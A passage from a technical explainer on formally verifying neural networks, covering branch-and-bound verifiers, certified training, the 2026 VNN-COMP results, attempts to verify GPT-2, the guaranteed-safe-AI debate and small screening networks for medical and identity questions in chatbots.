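Splitting the first node into its two modes solves the problem. If the node is off, its output is zero and the dose cannot be positive. If it is on, its output is s. The second node's output is at least s − 1, so the dose is at most

s − 0.95(s − 1) = 0.05s + 0.95,

which is 4 at the top of the range. Both cases stay below 5 units, and the property is proved.

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. The verifier picks an unstable node, creates one case for each mode, and recalculates the limits. It closes any case whose limit satisfies the property and splits the others again. The proof is complete when every case is closed, and the search stops if the verifier finds a counterexample. Once the verifier has split every unstable node, each remaining case is a linear problem that it can solve exactly.

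Each split can double the number of cases, so n unstable nodes can lead to 2ⁿ cases. Most proofs need far fewer because the verifier settles many cases before splitting every unstable node. A smaller input set usually makes the proof easier because it tends to leave more nodes stable, and stable nodes never need splitting.

The choice of which node to split matters too. If the verifier had split the dosing model's second node first and kept the original range for s, the limit in both cases would still have been 40.7 units. Tools therefore estimate how much each split would improve the limit before choosing one.

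### Using the split as a condition

Suppose the verifier has split both nodes of the dosing model. When the first is on and the second is off, the dose is s. The permitted glucose and insulin values allow s to reach 61. The second node is off only when s is below 1, but plain CROWN cannot use that condition.

β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, adds the condition to the formula with a multiplier β. In this case s − 1 is negative, so for any β ≥ 0

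dose ≤ s − β(s − 1).

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 1, and the limit falls from 61 units to 1.

| First node | Second node | Dose | Limit without the conditions | Limit with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.05s + 0.95 | 4 | 4 |
| on | off | s | 61 | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | −0.95(s − 1) | 114 | no such patient |

The last case is impossible, since the first sum is always larger than the second. Without the conditions, a verifier would report a limit of 114 units for patients who cannot exist. Xu and colleagues pointed out that branch and bound is incomplete if it cannot detect such contradictions, and they used a linear-programming solver to check for them. With β-CROWN, a contradiction makes the limit fall without bound as the multipliers grow.

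For a lower limit on any ReLU network, the full calculation is

smallest f(x) in the case ≥ max over α and β of min over x in X of L(x, α, β),

where L is the linear function that the backward pass produces, each α lies between 0 and 1, and each β is zero or more. Wang and colleagues proved that this method is sound and complete when combined with branch and bound, although rounding errors in the program are a separate matter. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains, it also removes the need to solve a linear program for each case, so a graphics processor (GPU) can evaluate thousands of cases at once.

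### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can split the input set instead of the nodes' modes. In the one-neuron network, interval arithmetic alone proves the property if the range of x is split into three pieces (−1 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1). The lower limits for these pieces are 0, −0.5 and 0, respectively.

Li and colleagues recommend this for control systems, which often have few inputs and use functions other than ReLU. Their tool, α,β-CROWN, usually cuts the range of the input with the largest product of coefficient aᵢ and range width, since that input contributes most to the uncertainty. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

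Splitting input ranges is infeasible for images. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and cutting each range in two would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers for image networks therefore split nodes instead.

### Exact solvers

Engineers can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver handles linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each unstable node with sum z and output h, the engineer adds a switch d that is either 0 or 1, and writes

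h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

These conditions force h to equal z when d is 1 and zero when d is 0. The solver searches over the switch settings using its own branch and bound.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, such as Reluplex and Marabou, combine a logical search over the nodes' modes with a procedure for linear inequalities. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, also records each combination of modes it finds to be impossible and avoids that combination in the rest of the search.

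According to Li and colleagues, these approaches typically scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs. A 2021 comparison by Wang and colleagues showed how much this mattered. On 100 properties of an image network, with a limit of one hour each, a MIP solver timed out on 68 per cent, branch and bound with linear programming on 36 per cent, and β-CROWN, which runs on GPUs, on 3 per cent. The linear-programming method examined about 1,000 cases per property in 39 minutes, while β-CROWN examined about 208,000 in two minutes.

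Exact solvers are still used for small problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses a MIP formulation for smaller networks, with α-CROWN providing the ranges for the hidden nodes.

### When to pay for a complete search

Li and colleagues describe the usual order of work. The tool first attacks the network with projected gradient descent, which starts from many inputs and repeatedly nudges each one towards a violation while keeping it inside X. If the attack fails, the tool calculates linear bounds without splitting. It starts branch and bound, with a time limit, only if these bounds are inconclusive.

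The first two steps take little compute and find most failures. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately simple tool that stopped after those steps found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs.

The slow step adds much more for some networks than for others. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits with five layers of 100 nodes. CROWN alone took less than a second per image and proved robustness for 16 per cent of them. A complete search, partly using a MIP solver, raised this to 70 per cent but took 102 seconds per image. For a larger image network, the complete search raised the share only from 24.1 to 24.8 per cent, which was the most it could prove because attacks had already changed the network's classification of all the other images.

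A hospital checking each new scan while the patient waits would have to use the fast method, but a manufacturer that needs one certificate for a fixed dosing network can run a complete search for days.

### Why attention is harder

Language models and many newer image models are transformers, which rely on a component called attention. For each piece of text or image (a token), the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies queries by keys to score every pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights.

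The multiplication is already a problem. In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies an uncertain value by a fixed weight, which is a linear operation. In attention, both the query q and the key k change with the input. If each lies between −1 and 1, one valid lower limit is the plane

qk ≥ −q − k − 1.

At q = k = 1 the product is 1, but the plane allows values as low as −3. A ReLU over the same range is always within 0.5 of its upper line. Each score adds up many products, so the errors accumulate. Splitting the ranges helps less than it does with a ReLU, because a product stays nonlinear on smaller ranges. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter but creates four cases.

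A second plane, q + k − 1, is exact at q = k = 1 and poor at the opposite corner. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes by taking the larger value at each point. The larger of two values A and B equals A + ReLU(B − A), so existing methods for ReLU, including optimised slopes, also apply to products. The method gave tighter results on most of their tests with models that classify the sentiment of a text, but ran more slowly. They say transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

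Softmax turns the scores s₁ to s_K into weights with the formula

weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

Every weight depends on every score. With two tokens whose scores lie between −1 and 1, each weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. A verifier that bounds each weight separately would allow both to be 0.88, even though the weights always add up to 1.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. It finds the smallest possible weighted sum of the softmax outputs, given only a range for each score. The paper proves that the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K scores. Sorting the coefficients of the sum reduces these to K + 1, so for 128 tokens the verifier checks 129 candidates.

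For a small model with the easy task of distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of correctly classified images that had a proof from 20 to 78 per cent. With all ten digits and the same size of change, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. In a synthetic test, the method certified 18 per cent of cases with four tokens, 0.7 per cent with 16, and none with 32 or more.

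Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method, including a better softmax formula, can get a tighter limit from the score ranges alone, so further progress has to come from tracking how the scores vary together. Even a short medical question contains more than a handful of tokens, which is one reason researchers use statistical methods such as randomised smoothing for larger models.

### Training a network to be verifiable

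Two networks can compute the same function but differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) also outputs the absolute value of x. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts each term between 0 and 1 and the output between 0 and 2, which proves y ≥ −0.5 without any slopes or splits.

In certified training, a network learns to give answers that are both correct and easy to prove. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. Certified training instead uses bound propagation to calculate an upper limit on the loss over every permitted change to a training image, and adjusts the weights to reduce that limit.

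Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that the best results currently come from interval bounds, even though these are the loosest. Most recent methods soften them. One called MTL-IBP minimises

w × (verified loss) + (1 − w) × (adversarial loss),

where the adversarial loss comes from the worst input that an attack finds. The verified loss is at least as high as the true worst case and the adversarial loss is at most as high, so the weight w sets a compromise between them. Another method, SABR, calculates interval bounds only for a small box around the attack's input.

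Training a network to keep its interval limits tight lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The limits widen in proportion to the size of the weights, so keeping them tight also restricts what the network can learn. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained with MTL-IBP. The narrower models use CNN-7, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as the standard design in this research, with seven convolutional and linear layers. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger ones in 200 classes. A change of 2/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by up to two levels.

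| Images | Permitted change | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts in 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 236 |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A developer who wants a guarantee against changes of eight levels, which a person would barely notice, has to accept a model that misclassifies more than 40 per cent of unaltered images.

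Methods have improved since 2018, when *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* reported comparable figures of 70.2 per cent standard and 50.0 per cent certified accuracy for changes of 2/255. But Kaulen and colleagues found that recent advances are smaller than published comparisons suggest, especially for larger changes. Researchers usually report one setting per method, and a different setting can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. When they tuned every method across the whole range of trade-offs, SABR was generally better at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. A buyer should therefore ask a developer for both accuracies at several settings.

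For medical images, losing this much accuracy is hard to justify. A triage program that misses more bleeds on ordinary scans would harm patients every day to protect against pixel changes that may never occur. The loss is easier to justify where an attacker has a motive to alter the input, or where the permitted changes match those that scanners really produce.

### How to read a timeout

Certified training doesn't remove the need for a complete search. α,β-CROWN ran 60,000 checks on the three models in the table and three wider versions, and 2,994 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. Running just those checks to that point would take a single machine almost 35 days.

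Certified accuracy counts a timeout as a failure to prove, so it is a lower bound on the share of images that are robust. For the first model in the table, the verifier proved 66.0 per cent of images robust and timed out on another 6.6 per cent, so the true share is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. For the wider version, it proved 60.3 per cent and timed out on 14.3 per cent, so the true share is between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent. The wider model could therefore be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy.

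The time limit also affects comparisons between papers, because a longer limit can raise a model's certified accuracy without any change to the model. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) allowed 600 seconds per image, while the earlier study whose set-up it followed allowed 1,800.

For a safety decision, the user should treat a timed-out property as unproved. The attack at the start of the run found no counterexample, but an attack is only a test and can miss one. In DiSanto and Aghdam's experiment on medical images, most of the questions Marabou left undecided turned out to have counterexamples. Undecided inputs may fail more often than decided ones, because inputs close to a violation tend to take longest.

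A verification run that stops early can still be useful. Wang and colleagues note that branch and bound gives a sound limit whenever it stops. If a search for a proof that the dose never exceeds 5 units ends with a limit of 5.3, the verifier has proved that the dose never exceeds 5.3 units, and a clinician may decide that this is acceptable. If the verifier was splitting the inputs into regions, it has also proved the 5-unit limit for the regions it closed. The developer can then restrict the network to patients in those regions and use a conventional rule for the rest.

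Otherwise the developer can try another verifier, allow more time, split the input set and verify each part separately, or retrain the network. Allowing more time is the least reliable option, because each additional unstable node can double the number of cases.

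## How large a network can be verified today

The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, provides the best public record of what verifiers can finish. The organisers run every tool on the same networks and properties, with the same time limits, on rented computers of equal cost. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track, or 94 per cent. Settling a property means either proving it or finding a counterexample, so a high share of settled properties does not mean the networks are safe.

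### Results by size

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six groups of networks. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet groups sort small photographs into 100 and 200 classes, respectively, and VGG-16 is a 2014 classifier that takes larger photographs. The vision transformers use attention.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Settled |
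|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

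Size clearly does not decide the outcome. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network and did worst on the second-smallest group.

Results on the ACAS Xu networks show how much faster verifiers have become. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on these 45 prototype networks in 2017. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs that score possible advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

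In 2017 the checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each one, and three tools settled all 186. Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds. The checks showed that 47 of the properties were false.

The vancomycin network has five inputs and about 9,000 parameters, so it is smaller than an ACAS Xu network. Verifiers can handle much larger networks, so they can check dosing controllers of this kind as long as the requirement can be written as a property of a single dose.

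Results for larger aviation networks are mixed. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from up to 800 sensor readings. α,β-CROWN proved 45 of the 62 properties for these networks and refuted the other 17. Another Collins benchmark has a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, and the tool refuted all six properties in that benchmark.

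### Why parameter count misleads

Parameters are the constants in a network's formulas, and multiplying by a known constant is easy for a verifier. The difficulty comes from the nodes whose behaviour is uncertain, and their number depends heavily on the input set.

The VGG-16 properties, for example, range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. If only one pixel can change, three input values are uncertain, one for each colour, instead of 150,528. Nodes in the early layers that don't receive that pixel keep the same value, so they add no uncertainty.

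Some networks have few inputs by design. One benchmark contains networks that generate a picture of a car at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. These networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 properties.

The size of the permitted input change matters as much as the size of the network. In the MetaRoom benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters recognise objects in a room while the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 properties, but the movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres. A robot's camera would move much further in normal use.

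Even the same function can be easy or hard to verify, depending on how a developer writes it. A benchmark called ReluSplitter takes an existing network and rewrites it so that more nodes are unstable, without changing any output. Here is a simple illustration of how this can work. Suppose a node's sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The node is stable and outputs z. The formula

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

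also equals z, but both of its nodes are unstable. Linear bounds that were exact before now place the output only somewhere between z − 0.5 and z + 0.5. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 ReluSplitter properties, but PyRAT settled 78 per cent of them and NNV less than half.

Architecture explains the two worst results in the table. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which use the sign function. This function outputs −1 for negative sums and 1 otherwise. If a ReLU node's sum lies between −r and r, the gap between its upper and lower lines is at most r/2, so a smaller input set gives tighter bounds. A sign node's bounds stay 2 apart at the jump from −1 to 1, however small r is. The vision transformers are difficult because attention multiplies uncertain values together and applies a softmax.

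Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains, standard tools must keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one GPU. The first layer of VGG-16 has about 3.2 million nodes. Storing one coefficient for each node-input pair would take about 1.9 terabytes, but the largest GPU in the competition had 24 gigabytes. Tools get around this by skipping coefficients that must be zero and nodes that are clearly stable. The paper instead spreads the matrices over several GPUs, using two techniques adapted from training large models.

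### Selection effects

The shares in the table also depend on which properties the organisers and teams chose, and some of these choices make verifiers look worse than they are.

For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could prove. For the vision transformers, they also removed most images on which a strong attack had found a counterexample. The 61.5 per cent therefore applies only to images that are neither easy to prove nor easy to refute, and the share for ordinary images would be higher.

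The benchmark on certified training shows how large this effect can be. α,β-CROWN had settled 95 per cent of the 60,000 checks on those networks. The benchmark's proposer picked 60 of these checks across the whole range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, the same tool settled 63 per cent of the 60.

Removing the counterexamples also means that a tool that wrongly claims a proof is unlikely to be caught. The tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 vision-transformer properties, far more than any other tool. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. ACT's vision-transformer result may be correct, but it is weak evidence that verifiers can now handle small transformers.

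Teams tune their verifiers for the competition, so they get better results than a newcomer would. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that teams choose their tools' settings before the final test properties become public. But many benchmarks return each year, so teams know what kind of network to expect. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers.

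An engineer with a new network has no such preparation. SuperSimple, the deliberately simple tool that stops before branch and bound, settled 46 per cent of the properties, which gives an idea of what a non-specialist could achieve. NeuralSAT, whose developers say it needs no tuning, settled 78 per cent.

Some networks are simplified versions of the ones people use. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the values inside a transformer, with a form that is easier to verify. The object-detection benchmark keeps the output format of the well-known detector YOLOv2 but uses a much smaller network and images of 52 by 52 pixels.

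For practical reasons, the competition normally limits the total time for all the properties in a benchmark to six hours, which leaves 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 image and 20 minutes for each VGG-16 property. A manufacturer could spend days on one important proof, so more may be possible for a single fixed network than the competition results show.

### GPT-2

Language models are harder to verify because they use attention and take words as input. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

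Running a language model on every possible text is infeasible. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of texts grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier with no access to the model's internals may have to try them all. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler mathematical machine that moves between a limited number of states. Researchers have known how to analyse these machines for decades. So far the translation is approximate and covers only a transformer with one layer. The number of model runs it needs also grows exponentially with text length, because it requires the model's output on every combination of two texts up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a length of two tokens, this would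 take more than 10¹⁸ runs.

Other researchers check a small region of embeddings around one text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report checking the whole of GPT-2, which they believe is a first for a language model of this size. They check whether the model predicts the same next token when any or all of the numbers in the embeddings change by up to 0.002. They tested 50 texts, at about 18 seconds each.

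For 45 of the 50 texts, the method certified that the predicted token keeps a higher score than its 19 closest alternatives. When it had to cover the whole vocabulary, it certified only 20 texts, mainly because its bound on the other 50,237 tokens is conservative, not because there was any sign that one of them could score higher.

The method uses a richer kind of set than most verifiers use. It keeps the products of queries and keys as exact quadratic formulas and enforces the constraint that the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The three lowest values already add up to 1, so they are the only possible combination, and the first weight must be 0.2 larger than the second. If the ranges were treated separately, the first two weights could be equal.

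Passing these sets from layer to layer still failed. On GPT-2's second layer, it certified nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the layers up to a given point as one function f and approximate it by a straight line around the original input x:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ + remainder.

Here δ is the change to the input, and J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. The remainder covers the difference between the straight line and the true function. For GPT-2's inner layers, J has 6,144 columns, one for each input number (eight tokens of 768 numbers each). To save computation, the method keeps 128 columns and moves the rest into the remainder.

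The result is valid only if the remainder is never larger than the method assumes. Zhang and colleagues estimated its maximum size by sampling inputs, then doubled the estimate as a safety margin. They also proved an upper limit, but it is much looser. On a small four-layer model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33 per cent of the proved limit, so using the proved limit would make the assumed remainder at least 75 times larger.

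Zhang and colleagues call their results sound, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. But sampling can miss the largest error, so even a doubled estimate may still be too low. Their end-to-end results are strong test evidence, but not proofs in the sense that the ACAS Xu results are.

The region is also too small to contain any text except the original, since radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another. A certificate of this kind shows that GPT-2 tolerates small numerical disturbances, but it cannot show that the model treats two wordings of a question the same way.

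Verification time rises steeply with model size. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether parts of the second layer keep giving most attention to the same token. For the smallest GPT-2, they certified 48 per cent of cases, and attacks failed in 78 per cent, so up to 30 per cent remained undecided. For the next version, with 355 million parameters, they halved the radius and certified 41 per cent, although attacks failed in 91 per cent. This model was three times the size, but the time for each text rose more than 100-fold, from about 22 seconds to 2,700.

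### One layer at a time

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used regions that contain real changes of wording. They study networks trained to imitate one layer of a language model. These networks have internal nodes that people can give labels such as "pathogen" or "workplace", which a safety auditor might read to see what the model is processing. The aim is to prove that the imitation and the real layer never differ by more than a stated amount δ.

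For each word in a text, Ladner and Althoff collected synonyms and formed a region containing the synonyms' embeddings and everything between them. Ideally, a verifier would carry this region through the model to the layer in question, but "these verifiers do not scale yet to the full model". Instead, they ran sample texts as far as each layer and drew a region around the results. Their proof covers everything in this second region, but it does not show that every wording the synonyms allow falls inside it.

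GPT-2 and its imitations differed greatly, especially in the later layers. Retraining one imitation with verification in mind reduced the proved limit on its difference from GPT-2 by about 90 per cent. Even so, the verifier could guarantee only two or three of the 20 most active labels when the wording changed.

Ladner and Althoff suggest a way to join such proofs. A verifier would analyse each block of the model separately and calculate a region that contains all its outputs. If each block's output region fits inside the region already verified for the next block, the proofs cover the whole model. So far the regions don't fit. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the verified region is about five times too small. Enlarging it would make the bounds looser, which could cause the check to fail at the next block.

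A better verifier would solve only part of the problem. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases. No verifier can prove robustness for those texts, because the property is false. Many of the changes may be harmless, since a different word can reasonably lead to a different continuation. A useful property would have to allow these and forbid only changes that affect safety, and nobody has a formula for such a property.

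Several groups are working on tighter bounds for transformers. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes adjustable linear bounds for the products in attention. NeuralSAT's developers are working on ZonoGPT (2026), which they present as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

### Models in use

Manufacturers seldom publish the size of the networks in their medical products, so research models are the best guide. Researchers often train DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, to read chest X-rays. The segmentation model MedSAM is larger. Google's MedGemma models, which handle medical text and images, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Kimi K2, a general-purpose model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, is also open-weight.

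| Model | Parameters | Compared with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin network | 9,000 | 1/14,000 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 million | 1/16 |
| MedSAM | 94 million | 3/4 |
| MedGemma | up to 27 billion | 220 times |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 8,000 times |

Both medical image models have fewer parameters than VGG-16, but parameter count alone understates how hard MedSAM would be to verify. MedSAM takes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in three colour channels, or more than three million input values, and it relies on attention. It has over 1,000 times as many parameters as the image-classifying transformers on which α,β-CROWN left nearly 40 per cent of the properties undecided.

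A DenseNet-sized classifier is a more realistic target. Verifiers can already prove that networks of a similar size are robust to very small input changes, though usually with smaller images. Training the classifier to be verifiable would help, but it would reduce accuracy.

The gap is far larger for language models. The check of GPT-2, a model from 2019, relied on sampling and covered no other wording. Ladner and Althoff verified imitations of single layers in Llama 3.2, a model with a billion parameters, but a current open-weight model can be 1,000 times larger.

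### Progress from year to year

Better algorithms and faster GPUs have made small networks much faster to verify. If a property that took a day to check in 2017 now takes two seconds, the check has become about 43,000 times faster. But each additional unstable node can double the number of cases, and 43,000 is only a little more than 2¹⁵, so in the worst case nine years of progress would let a verifier handle only about 15 more unstable nodes in the same time. In practice the increase has been much larger, because the bounds have also become tighter. Further progress on large networks will have to come mainly from better bounds, since faster computers alone cannot keep up with the doubling.

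Recent progress is hard to measure, even though the 2025 and 2026 competitions used the same types of computer and the same overall time limits. α,β-CROWN won both. The two reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, but the tool fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, behind Vibecheck, a new tool, and PyRAT, which had moved to a machine with a GPU. This suggests that NeuralSAT faced stronger competitors in 2026, although it also lost points for wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues say that future competitions could include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

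The range of problems has grown more than the size of the networks. The main track went from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026. A new version of the competition's specification language can describe properties that involve several networks, or several runs of the same one. An engineer could use it to state that raising one input never lowers the output, or that a retrained model stays close to its predecessor. But VGG-16 has been in the competition since 2022, and no image classifier added since then is larger.

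### Vibecheck and AI-written proofs

AI coding agents may speed up the development of verification tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second in its first competition, with 97 per cent of the winner's score, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. It settled 3,108 properties in the main track, compared with 1,378 for nnenum, an older tool from the same laboratory.

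Vibecheck mostly combines other researchers' published methods, such as bound propagation, zonotopes and optimised slopes. Its developers describe one part, a fast branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, as "maybe new". The result is good evidence that an agent guided by experts can quickly build a verifier close to the best available, but weaker evidence that agents can surpass the best. Vibecheck solved one more TinyImageNet property than α,β-CROWN but fewer of the transformer and traffic-sign properties, where existing methods struggle most.

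Cheaper engineering is still valuable. Many tools fail on a new network because they do not support one of its operations, and an agent could add the missing code. A company could also build a verifier for its own type of controller, which few could afford before. It would then need to confirm that the verifier is sound.

AI systems can also write mathematical proofs. Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to help put their proofs into Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq. It does not matter whether a person or an AI wrote such a proof, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow. AI could help produce better bounds for attention, or general theorems like the one that reduced any number of vancomycin doses to one.

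A mathematical theorem often has a short proof that depends on a good idea. Proving a property of one particular trained network is a different task, because the network's weights may have no pattern to exploit. The shortest proof may then be a list of millions of cases. An AI system that excels at mathematics could find tighter bounds and better ways to divide the cases, but a short proof may not exist.

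### The guaranteed-safe-AI dispute

Some researchers want to use proof for AI systems far more powerful than a dosing controller. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers should supply three things with such a system. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. This evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex, is a coauthor.

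The vancomycin study is a small example of the same plan. Its world model is the formula for how the body absorbs and removes the drug, its specification is the toxic limit, and its verifier is Marabou combined with Rocq.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. To prove that an AI system cannot cause harm, he argued, people would need far more accurate models of things like the human body than they have, and measurements precise enough to use in them. He also doubted that AI would provide such models in time to deal with the dangers.

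The vancomycin study partly supports Dickson. The network passed its check even though the formula assumed the wrong route of administration, and a much more powerful verifier would not have detected that error.

Supporters of the proposal, including its co-author Nora Ammann in a 2025 reply to critics, do not promise certainty about the world. A world model can cover a range of values when the exact one is unknown, as when a dosing property allows for error in the blood test. People can also criticize a written model. Anyone who knows how doctors give vancomycin can find the mistake in the formula, but an assumption hidden in test cases is much harder to spot.

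No verifier can handle the large models that the proposal is meant for. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested a way around this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). A powerful AI system would write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program is safe. People would check the proof and run the program, so nobody would have to verify the neural network that wrote them.

Replacing a neural network with an ordinary program could work well for dosing, where such a program is often enough. It is less promising for reading X-rays or holding a conversation, because developers use neural networks for tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write. An AI system might eventually discover such rules, but the resulting program could be as large and hard to understand as the network it replaced.

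The proposal is therefore most realistic for narrow control tasks where people understand the physics or physiology well. Better verifiers would remove one obstacle for large language models, but developers would still need a specification of which answers are harmful and a world model that covers what users do with the language model's answers.

A more modest approach is to leave the language model unverified and prove properties of a small network that screens its inputs. The safeNLP networks, which screen for medical questions and for questions about whether the user is talking to an AI, have only about 4,000 parameters each.

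## What has been verified for medical and disclosure chatbots

Researchers have verified the two small safeNLP networks, which could screen a chatbot's incoming messages for identity and medical questions. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) explain how they built these networks. Nobody has proved that a chatbot always admits to being an AI, or that it never gives unsafe medical advice.

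### From a sentence to a box

The identity questions come from R-U-A-Robot, a dataset that David Gros, Yu Li and Zhou Yu published in 2021. It has 6,800 English sentences. In 2,720 of them the user asks whether the system is human, sometimes indirectly, as in "I'm a man, what about you?" Another 680 are ambiguous, and the remaining 3,400 are about something else. Casadio and colleagues counted the ambiguous sentences as identity questions because an unnecessary disclosure does less harm than a missing one.

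Gavin Abercrombie and Verena Rieser collected the medical set from Reddit. It has 1,417 medical queries, which they graded by risk, and 1,500 non-medical ones. Few of the medical queries were graded serious or critical, so Casadio and colleagues merged all the grades into one class. Their network therefore learns to identify medical queries, but not which ones would be dangerous to answer wrongly.

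Each property starts from one sentence, such as "Are you a robot?" A program makes variants with typing errors ("Are you a ronot?") and others with a word missing, repeated or out of order. The language model Vicuna then rephrases the whole sentence. When Casadio and colleagues combined these three kinds of change, they made 16 variants of each sentence.

Sentence-BERT, a language model trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together, turns the original and its variants into embeddings, which the researchers reduce to 30 numbers each. They then take the lowest and highest value in each of the 30 positions among the variants. These ranges define the smallest box, in those coordinates, that contains every variant. Before taking the ranges, the researchers rotate the coordinates to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most, which makes the boxes smaller.

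The classifier takes the 30 numbers as input. It has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU nodes and two outputs, which score the two classes. That makes 30 × 128 + 128 weights and biases in the hidden layer and 128 × 2 + 2 in the output layer, or 4,226 parameters. The property is

*for every x in the box, the score for "flag this message" is higher than the score for "let it through".*

### The 2026 result

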